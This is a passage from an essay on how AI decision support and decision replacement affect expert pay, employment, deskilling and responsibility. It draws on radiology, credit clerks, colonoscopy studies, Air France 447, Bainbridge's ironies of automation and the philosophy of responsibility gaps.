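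Accounting clerks and inventory clerks illustrate the theory. Computers took over a lot of routine work in both jobs. Accounting clerks stopped doing basic bookkeeping and were left with the problems that needed specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks still counted, stocked and weighed goods, but no longer calculated or checked prices.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Typical real hourly wage, 1980 | Typical real hourly wage, 2018 |
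|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 percent while their number fell by almost a third. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 percent while their number nearly tripled. Two occupations are too few to prove a theory, and other factors also affected these jobs. Online shopping probably created jobs for stock clerks, and Autor and Thompson concede that fewer, more productive clerks may have been able to do all the bookkeeping businesses needed.

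Across all 303 occupations, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations in expertise was associated with wages about 1.8 percent higher and employment about 5 percent lower. That is a large rise, since even clerical and administrative work, the broad group whose expertise rose fastest, averaged only about 0.03 per decade. At the same level of expertise, occupations that gained 10 percent more tasks had wages about 3 percent higher and employment about 14 percent higher. A job can therefore lose workers because it has become more expert, in which case pay tends to rise, or because it has fewer tasks, in which case pay tends to fall.

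These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also ran a test that comes closer to showing cause and effect. They calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if computers had removed all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Wages later rose in the occupations that stood to gain expertise and fell in those that stood to lose it. They detected an effect on employment only when they left out four occupations that shrank drastically, including telephone operators and textile machine operators.

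The exceptions to the theory matter for AI. The theory assumes that every job includes some tasks that need no special training but that no machine can do, so less expert newcomers always have work. Telephone operators were an exception because automation left hardly any such tasks in their job.

### Applying the theory to people who decide

A physician who renews prescriptions might have four tasks, rated here in parentheses: finding the record (1), checking for interactions and overdue tests (2), asking the patient about side effects (3) and weighing the risks when the facts conflict (4). The ratings are invented, but their order seems reasonable.

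Decision support usually removes search and paperwork. A program that finds the record and prepares the order takes away task 1 and some of task 2, leaving the physician in the position of the accounting clerk. A program that decides by itself also takes away task 4. If only the conversation with the patient remains, a nurse could do the job, and the physician is in the position of the inventory clerk. Agrawal and colleagues similarly expect decision rights to move to whoever still has something to add.

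A task can be hard to automate and still not earn higher pay. Autor and Thompson point out that greeting customers takes sophisticated abilities that most adults have. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Fortune that a computer can't hold a crying patient's hand. She is right, but so can many people who are not radiologists. The need for compassion is a good reason to keep a person in the room, but it does little to explain why that person should earn a radiologist's salary.

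Selective automation is hard to capture in a list of tasks because it removes the easy cases but leaves the task in the job. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 mammograms, of which 60 are plainly normal and take 3 minutes each, and 40 are difficult and take 12 minutes each. The full set takes her 11 hours. If a system like Vara's reports the 60 normal ones without her, the rest take 8 hours. Automation has removed 60 percent of her cases but only 27 percent of her working time, and all the remaining work requires her expertise.

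The theory suggests the radiologist's pay should rise, but that also depends on how her employer calculates it. If she earns $10 per mammogram, she used to make about $91 an hour. With only the difficult mammograms left, she makes $50 an hour. The fee would have to rise to about $18 just to restore her old income.

She must also be better than the machine at difficult cases. An AI hands over the cases it is unsure about, and people may be unsure about them too. In the fact-checking experiment, people did better than GPT-4o on the statements it was least sure about, but still got more than a third of them wrong. A hospital would not pay much extra for such a modest advantage if a cheaper reader could offer the same.

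### Radiology after ten years of predictions

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States instead grew by about 10 percent over the decade, and that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. In May 2026 employers had 7,469 open postings, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

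The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects radiology employment to grow faster than overall employment from 2024 to 2034, by 5 percent compared with 3 percent, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Advertised pay is somewhat lower than the salary survey suggests. Carey's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns* reports that daytime jobs offered around $500,000 in an analysis of 4,333 listings from early 2026. Jobs with less desirable hours offered about $45,000 less, which is odd in a shortage, although 77 percent of the listings gave no schedule.

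Hinton's timetable was wrong, but these figures are mostly evidence about decision support, because radiologists still read the scans. Jeff Chang, who used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift as an emergency radiologist, now runs a company whose AI drafts the conclusions of radiology reports. It saves a radiologist close to an hour of writing per shift. Radiologists' pay has risen, as the theory predicts when a machine takes over one of the easier tasks.

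However, AI may not be the reason. Radiology caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is ageing, and new radiologists spend five or six years in residency. When demand for specialists grows faster than supply, their pay rises even without AI.

Payment rules also discourage replacing radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. A market report by the data company MedScout, summarised in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), found that reimbursement determines which imaging tools hospitals widely adopt. It also found that hospitals short of radiologists are buying AI to handle more scans rather than to replace the people who read them. This evidence can't show what will happen to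 radiologists' pay where software reports normal scans on its own.

Faster reading of scans can also increase the need for workers to take them. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, describes a shortage of radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. The area has about 2,920, roughly 600 fewer than expected for its size, and employers make about one hire for every four postings. An ageing workforce is part of the cause. The job pays a median of about $142,000 there and doesn't require a bachelor's degree. Jones helps run a training programme for technologists at the University of California, San Francisco, so he has an interest in drawing attention to the shortage.

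### Credit checkers

Lending has gone further towards replacing workers. Credit authorisers, checkers and clerks look into applicants' finances and approve credit. Their number in the United States fell by 26.2 percent between May 2022 and May 2025, according to official figures reported by Boesler in *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI*. This was the steepest fall among 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had identified as exposed to AI.

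A quarter of credit clerk jobs disappeared, whereas the theory predicts more clerks on lower pay when software takes only the expert part of the job. The likely reason is that lenders can automate the simple tasks as well. The applicant types in her own details, the software calculates a score, and a template produces the letter. An inventory clerk still has boxes to move after a computer takes over the calculations, but a credit clerk, like the telephone operators, may have nothing left to do.

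Recent AI probably explains only part of the fall. Lenders were using automated scores long before ChatGPT, and interest rates rose sharply after May 2022, which reduced borrowing. The figures also don't show how the remaining clerks' pay changed, so they are only a partial test of the theory.

Insurance claims reviewers probably fall between the two kinds of clerk. An insurer can pay a claim for a cancelled flight without human review, because the airline's records show that the flight was cancelled, but someone still has to inspect a flooded house. As software takes over working out what the policy covers, the inspector may need to know less about insurance than today's reviewer does, and the insurer could hire from a larger pool at lower pay.

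### The work that remains

Utah's renewal pilot gives a rough idea of how much work is left after replacement. If Doctronic's program kept escalating 280 of every 1,000 requests in the third phase, physicians would see those 280 and a 5 to 10 percent sample of the other 720, or 316 to 352 cases instead of 1,000. If the company retuned the program to stop escalating the roughly 87 cases that reviewers thought didn't need it, physicians would see 233 to 274.

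Most of that work is *handling exceptions*. Some exceptions need a physician, such as a patient whose new symptoms might come from the drug. Others may need only a clerk, such as a photograph of a pill bottle that is too blurred to read. An employer that sorts them will send the blurred photographs to cheaper staff, so physicians will have fewer cases, and those cases will be harder on average.

*Auditing* needs people who can judge a case without relying on the program's answer, so it should pay well. But it creates few jobs, because the number of cases auditors need to check barely grows with the number of decisions. If a program gets 1 percent of cases wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one error, whether the program handles 10,000 cases a year or a million. Auditors need larger samples to find rare but serious errors, or to check particular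 drugs or groups of patients.

*Setting thresholds* falls to even fewer people. The clinic's rule is to renew if the risk of kidney damage is below 4 percent, and somebody had to choose that figure. That person needs to understand both the medicine and the statistics. Lowering the figure to 3 percent would affect every patient whose risk is between 3 and 4 percent, and the same small group could set it for a thousand clinics. A physician who used to make this judgment for her own patients would no longer make it, although the expertise would be worth more than ever to the few people who still used it.

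The work of *explaining decisions* grows with the number of people who object. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants a year, 5 percent of them contest the refusal, and each review takes an hour. The reviews would take 500 hours a year, less than a third of a full-time job. The pay will depend on what the employee is allowed to do. Almost anyone could do the job if it only involves reading out the reason on a screen. But an employee who can reopen the file and reverse the refusal, as European data protection rules require of a meaningful human review, needs most of the expertise the old credit officer had.

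These roles suit people who already know the work well. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'* that employers already ask for more in entry-level jobs than beginners can offer, which raises the question of how juniors will learn the work.

### What a reserved signature is worth

The law reserves some acts, such as prescribing a drug, for licensed professionals. If a program did all the expert work and the professional only signed, the signature would still function as an expert task in Autor and Thompson's terms, because the program can't provide it and unlicensed workers can't compete for the job.

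Letting only physicians sign renewals protects their jobs less than it seems to, because signing takes so little time. Suppose a health system handles 120,000 renewals a year. At 10 minutes each, they take 20,000 hours, enough work for about 12 full-time physicians. If the physicians only sign, at 30 seconds each, the renewals take 1,000 hours, or about seven months of one physician's time. Physicians with plenty of other patients will hardly notice. Those who relied on renewals for their income will compete for the signatures, and the fee will fall unless a regulator or the profession sets it.

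A fixed fee would protect them only until the payer revised it. There is a hint of this in radiology, where Medicare requires a physician's final read, yet Chang told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the payment keeps going down. Radiologists' incomes have risen anyway, while each has had to read more scans. Their case can't settle the question, though, because they still read the scans themselves and their signatures still reflect expert judgment.

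Autor and Thompson found that wages fell where expertise fell, but they could not tell with confidence how much of this came from lower pay for the same workers and how much from the arrival of less expert ones. Their estimates therefore don't settle whether a licence would protect wages, since it would keep out the less expert newcomers but would not stop an employer from paying less to workers who have become easier to replace with one another.

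An expert's signature would keep more of its value if the law limited how many cases one person could sign in a day, or if signers were financially liable for mistakes, which would give them a reason to check each case. Without either, the signature is valuable only because a rule requires it, and governments can change or suspend such rules, as Utah did for its pilots. If signing takes no work and carries no risk, it is hard to see why anyone would keep paying a physician's rate for it.

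### The missing office jobs

The broadest recent evidence on hiring comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which a former commerce secretary co-founded. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises the findings. According to the report, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

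They also found that in industries where AI use is widespread, the share of job postings aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed across the broader economy. This difference is better evidence of an effect of AI than the 1.5 million figure, which depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. But the industries that use AI most may also have hired most eagerly during the pandemic, and the researchers name the end of that hiring boom and higher interest rates as possible causes.

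The timing counts against AI as the main explanation. Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), a summary from February, dates the start of job losses in finance, insurance, information and business services to late 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so generative AI can hardly have started the decline, although it may have prolonged it. McKinsey cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who attribute much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work, because novices are harder to train at a distance. It also cites Yale's Budget Lab, which found no clear effect of AI on the economy as a whole but considers the growing gap between younger and older graduates consistent with AI having an effect.

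*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. In the occupations with the heaviest use, it found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 but no detectable change in employment. The lowest earners lost the most, and there was no significant effect on top earners. If this is right, AI has not yet reduced the pay of most highly paid experts. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm, and their data cover only about two years after the change they are trying to explain.

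Employers are more optimistic. Higher Ed Dive's *More employers say AI is driving, not reducing, job growth* describes a ZipRecruiter survey in which 30 percent of employers expected AI to be the main reason for adding staff in 2027, while 21 percent expected it to reduce their staff. A year earlier, more had expected cuts than growth. These answers are forecasts, and ZipRecruiter makes its money from hiring.

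AI is a plausible cause of some of the fall in hiring, especially of beginners, but nobody has shown how much. The figures combine people who make decisions with people who type, sell and schedule, and they don't separate offices where AI advises from those where it decides. Goldman Sachs economists came closest to making that second distinction. According to Boesler, they found that openings had fallen below pre-pandemic levels in occupations where AI is likely to replace workers, and had fallen more gradually in those where it is likely to assist them.

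### Older machines and cheaper decisions

Autor and Thompson's estimates come from a period when computers followed written rules. By their count, two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared between 1977 and 2018 were routine. Their formal model also assumes that machines take over less expert tasks first. AI may not follow that order. A program can estimate the risk to a woman's kidneys from her record, which takes a physician years to learn, but it can't draw her blood, which a technician learns much faster. Jobs could therefore lose their most expert tasks first, and more of them would then change as the inventory clerks' jobs did. This is consistent with the theory, but the historical estimates can't show how common it will be. Autor and Thompson call their evidence illustrative, not definitive.

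The effect on jobs also depends on how many more decisions people want when each one costs less. In the mammogram example, the radiologist's reading time fell from 11 hours to 8 for every 100 women, so the number of mammograms would have to rise by 37.5 percent to keep the same number of radiologists busy. Such a rise is possible, since caseloads across radiology grew by 25 percent in about seven years. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, compares radiologists with accountants, who moved into advisory work when spreadsheets automated their calculations.

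Mehr News' *پیش بینی آینده رادیولوژیستها باوجود هوش مصنوعی* summarises a journal article with three scenarios for radiologists in 2035. In all three, AI does more routine reading on its own, people remain responsible, and radiologists spend more time on complex cases. The scenarios differ on jobs, pay and status. In the optimistic one, radiologists keep their jobs because demand for imaging and new diagnostic services grows faster than each radiologist's output.

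Some decisions leave little room for such growth. A hospital can scan more patients for more reasons, but a screening programme invites women of a certain age at fixed intervals, so its numbers change only if its rules do. A benefits office that can decide a claim for a tenth of the cost will not find ten times as many people who qualify, though it could use the savings to look properly at the claims it now refuses.

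## Supervising a system one no longer practises against

Auditing a program and handling its exceptions call for people who know the work well. But once the program does most of the work, those people get less practice, and their successors may never get enough.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before modern AI. She observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails. The operator no longer does the routine work and so loses the practice it gave.

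Operators who stop practising lose skill. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly and in a few steps, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. After years of only watching, an expert may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall quickly only what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching can't replace that experience.

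People usually take over from an automated system because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to act at once on an alarm doesn't have that time.

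Watching the system does not keep people ready. Even a highly motivated person can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour, so alarms have to do it, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Keeping a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the computer decides faster than a person can, using more information, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

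Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She accepts that frequent alarms would give operators plenty of experience, so how well her argument applies to an AI depends on how often it hands over cases. Doctronic's program passed 28 percent of renewal requests to physicians, and at that rate they would stay in practice. If a better program escalated one request in 1,000, a physician responsible for 10,000 requests a year would see ten of them.

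### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. About three and a half hours later, while the captain was resting outside the cockpit, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The two copilots had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, in the dark and in light turbulence, with false speed readings.

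| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| First seconds | One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| About 30 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning begins and sounds for 54 seconds |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
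| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose. The copilot flying the aircraft mostly kept it raised, and everyone on board died. The stall warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the measured speeds became so low that the computers treated them as invalid, and started again when he correctly lowered the nose.

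The crew of Air France Flight 447 had less than a minute before the continuous stall warning began, and less than four minutes after that to understand it. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, French investigators found that neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Neither had training in hand-flying the jet at high altitude.

The accident closely fits Bainbridge's account of the takeover. It is weaker evidence that skill fades, because the copilots could not have lost a skill they had never been taught. More practice at ordinary flying might not have saved them if they had done it only at low altitude with working instruments.

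### What happened to endoscopists

Colonoscopy provides the most direct evidence on whether professionals get worse at a task after working with AI. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

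Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had an average of more than 27 years' experience. Their unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 points). The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

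Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, and busier doctors may have hurried, though the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The centres with the highest initial rates also saw the largest falls, which could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

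The AI-assisted examinations found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than the doctors had achieved unaided before the AI arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI looks good in randomised trials partly because the doctors in the comparison group have become worse at finding adenomas without it.

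A later trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

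| Group | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while AI was in use on other days |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was removed |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was removed |

The Norwegian result does not rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the statistical uncertainty allows a fall to about 23 percent. The inexperienced doctors had around 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some harm caused by the AI. Several of them also performed few examinations in that phase.

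*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years. As in Poland, doctors worked both with and without it, but their unaided detection did not decline. The researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) accepts that studies of deskilling differ too much to support firm conclusions. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* also calls the evidence inconsistent.

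If the fall in Poland was real, it may have been a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised for decades, and Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. Doctors used to waiting for a marker might search less carefully on days without AI, then recover once it was permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. Attention should be easier to restore than skill, but restoring either later would not help patients examined in the meantime.

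All three studies concern decision support, and the doctors still performed every examination, so the studies can't show what happens to a radiologist who stops reading most mammograms.

### Supervising AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. An agent produces plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Its user has to approve one request after another and begins to do so out of habit. The user also does less of the underlying work and so gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot a bad plan.

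Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train AI systems on people's reactions to them, which did not happen with Bainbridge's plants. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may produce more of them, which would make later supervision even harder.

The evidence comes from several fields. Software developers who supervised coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity. Mitchell and colleagues also cite the Polish endoscopists and developers' accounts of struggling to pay attention.

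This evidence gives good support to the claim that people often supervise agents badly, but much weaker support to the claim that supervising makes them worse at it. The evidence on developers' shortcuts covers how they work now, with no comparison to how they worked before. Brain connectivity during essay writing is very different from the ability to catch an agent's mistake, and the Polish result is disputed. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility but did not measure it.

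They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. This makes agents harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to cope. A study that tested how well the same supervisors detected errors at the start and again after six months would be more informative than either argument.

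### How juniors learn

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. Selective automation creates a similar problem by removing the easy cases that juniors would have started on. If software reports 60 of every 100 mammograms as normal, a trainee who reads only the other 40 gets little practice at recognising an ordinary healthy breast.

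AI can help trainees while they are using it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five trials with 3,158 patients and finds higher detection with AI, but identifies later performance without AI as the priority for research. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) describes an editorial warning that trainees could come to depend on the software, and that it could hide their lack of skill until they have to work without it.

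Easy work also helps to pay for training. The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo modelled this bargain in 2017 and later extended their work to AI. In the 2017 model, an expert trains an apprentice who has no money, so he pays her with his labour. Suppose a finished expert produces 1 a year, an apprentice with a fraction x of the skill produces x, and both discount the future at a rate r. The apprentice works for no more than his keep until his training ends at time T. He can leave earlier and earn x a year on his own, so he stays only as long as

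x(t) ≤ e^(−r(T − t))

The expert wants him to be productive, so she teaches him up to this limit. If she taught him any faster, he would leave. Her gain is his total output over the apprenticeship, discounted to the start. This equals T × e^(−rT), which is largest when T = 1/r. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the apprenticeship lasts ten years. She teaches him 1/e of the skill, about 37 percent, at the outset, and gains 1/(er), or about 3.7 years of an expert's output.

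AI can be added to this model in a simple way. Suppose it does any work that needs less than a fraction a of the full skill, at almost no cost. People then earn only what they add above a, and the expert's gain shrinks to (1 − a)/(er). If teaching costs her k, training collapses when

(1 − a)/(er) < k

When k is 1.5 years of an expert's output, that happens once a exceeds about 0.59. The expert also has to teach more of the skill before she gets anything in return. At a = 0.5, she must teach 68 percent of it at the outset instead of 37 percent.

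AI that makes fully trained experts more productive has the opposite effect. If it raises their output from 1 to 1.5, the threshold rises to about 89 percent, even if their teaching time becomes 50 percent more expensive. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI raises the value of experts enough to offset the lost value of beginners. Training could also continue past the threshold if a hospital or the state covered part of the cost k.

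This calculation concerns one expert and one apprentice. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) studies the whole economy, where technology also changes which experts novices learn from, and therefore how much the next generation of experts knows. It cites related work in which a sudden advance in AI causes firms to freeze hiring and then alternate between having too many juniors and too few.

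### Keeping supervisors able to supervise

The oldest remedy for lost practice is a simulator. Bainbridge thought a very simple one could teach how a process normally behaves, but fast reactions need a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she also recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. Pilots could have practised for the fault on Air France 447, false speed readings at high altitude, because icing of the speed probes was foreseeable. A new error in a prescribing program may not be foreseeable, in which case staff could not rehearse it in advance.

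Regular unaided work is the remedy most often proposed for clinicians. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift. In a letter about the Polish study, with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed scheduled practice with the AI off and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar exercises.

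None of these studies compared different amounts of unaided practice. The Polish study was not designed to do so, but 47 percent of the examinations at its centres after the AI arrived were unaided. Working without AI almost half the time was not enough to prevent the doctors from getting worse, if they did get worse. If they didn't, the study gives no reason to expect that they needed the practice. Budzyń and colleagues, who described their work as hypothesis-generating in reply to the letters, want randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in random order.

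An organisation can also *rotate cases back to people* by giving them a random share of the cases the AI would normally decide. This adds few errors if people are only slightly less accurate than the AI. In the fact-checking experiment, people were about 2 points worse than the AI on some of its confident cases, so returning 5 percent of such cases would add about one error per 1,000. The clinic could avoid even these errors by comparing the person's answer with the AI's before acting, and it could use the same cases to audit the program.

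Rotation within a day may help too. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* reports on 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. With AI, the adenoma detection rate was 49.9 percent in a doctor's first three procedures of the day and 39.9 percent in later ones. Without AI, it stayed at around 40 percent all day. The researchers suspect that repeated alerts tire people. If so, supervisors may need shorter shifts than people who do the work themselves. However, this was a secondary analysis, and no one has yet tested a schedule based on it.

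The planted errors proposed earlier as a way to pay reviewers for being careful can also show when a supervisor needs a break or retraining. Airport security already uses them by inserting images of weapons into baggage scans. But Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling supervisors afterwards which errors were planted would reduce that problem, but it would not restore lost skills.

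Another proposal is to make supervision a profession of its own. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes experts in the subject from *oversight experts*, who are trained to detect AI failures. An oversight expert might know that a model tends to misread negations or invent sources, which a physician may never have learned. But an oversight expert who has never treated a patient would struggle to recognise a plausible but wrong treatment, and Bainbridge's point about practice applies to oversight experts too. A team with both kinds of expert seems more promising than either alone, though the paper's workshops did not compare these options.

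In the workshops, small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and focus on those answers, or to check borderline grades. They also wanted a clear role and colleagues to consult. Faas and colleagues treat motivation as part of effective supervision, since a person may have the knowledge and power to intervene but no longer care enough to do so.

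### When losing a skill does no harm

Some skills are not worth keeping. In their letter, van de Sande and colleagues describe *skill reallocation*, in which clinicians practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist who relies on AI to spot polyps might take more care to expose every fold of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues compare this to the use of calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

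A rough calculation shows that an occasional breakdown would not cancel the benefit of using AI. In a study of US veterans' hospitals that Calafiore describes, adenoma detection rose by 4.2 points, from 50.7 to 54.9 percent, after AI became available. Suppose that doctors' detection rate without the AI then fell 6 points from its original level, as it did in Poland. The AI would have to be unavailable for more than 41 percent of examinations before patients as a group were worse off than if the hospitals had never adopted it. The figures come from different countries, and the true numbers may differ.

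Breakdowns are also harmless if the work can wait. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. If a clinic's program fails on Tuesday, renewals of acne cream can wait until Thursday, so staff don't need to be able to process them all by hand. But an aircraft can't stop in flight, and a patient who runs out of a blood thinner can't safely wait a week.

The comparison with calculators fails when automation can mislead. Arithmetic doesn't change, so a calculator that worked yesterday will almost certainly work today. A clinical program can become wrong when a drug or the patient population changes, yet still produce answers that look normal. Noticing the error requires much of the knowledge needed to make the decision oneself. If everyone with that knowledge has retired, the clinic may not realise that it still needs it.

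## Whether anyone is to blame when the machine decided

When a program makes a fatal mistake and nobody notices in time, it can be hard to say who is to blame. Some philosophers argue that in certain cases nobody is. Others worry more that people will blame whoever was closest, even if that person could have done little to prevent it.

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department at night with a sudden, severe headache. His brain scan shows a small bleed, but the report says the scan is normal. The hospital sends him home, and he dies the next day. The same misreading could happen in three ways:

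- (a) The AI flags the bleed. A radiologist looks at the scan, takes the flag for a false alarm and reports a normal result.
- (b) The AI classifies the scan as normal. A radiologist looks at it, agrees and signs the report.
- (c) The AI classifies the scan as normal and issues the report itself. No radiologist looks.

Cases (a) and (b) are decision support, and case (c) is decision replacement.

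### Causing, deserving blame, answering and paying

A person *causes* a harm if something she did or failed to do contributed to it. She is *blameworthy* if she did wrong without a good excuse, so that resentment or criticism is fitting. She is *answerable* if she owes the people affected an explanation and a justification. She is *liable* if the law requires her to pay for the harm.

An example from the philosopher Bernard Williams shows that someone can be responsible in one sense but not in another. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He caused the death but isn't to blame for it. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that the driver still owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented the death. Treating it as bad luck that had nothing to do with him would be disrespectful. His insurer may have to pay,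 although it didn't cause the death or do anything wrong.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which blame seems due although nobody meets the conditions for being blamed. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the idea for learning machines, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to weapons. Their shared argument has four premises:

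1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning system decides, nobody has enough control over that particular decision, or enough foresight of it.
3. The system itself can't be to blame.
4. Somebody ought to be to blame, as a person who had made the same decision would be.

Matthias explains the second premise with the operating manual. A manual describes what a machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as described takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behaviour changes with experience. In one of his examples, lifts that learn the traffic patterns of an office tower leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer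 could not have predicted this. Since the lifts learn by trial and error, they have to make some mistakes to improve.

This part of the argument is weaker for a program that stops learning before a hospital installs it, because the hospital can test the exact version it will use. But Matthias also points out that a neural network contains no list of what it has learned. Testers can only feed it cases and observe the results, and they may never try a scan like this man's.

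In another of his examples, which resembles case (c), a program diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. An expert who verified each diagnosis could take responsibility for it, but the program is used because no expert is available.

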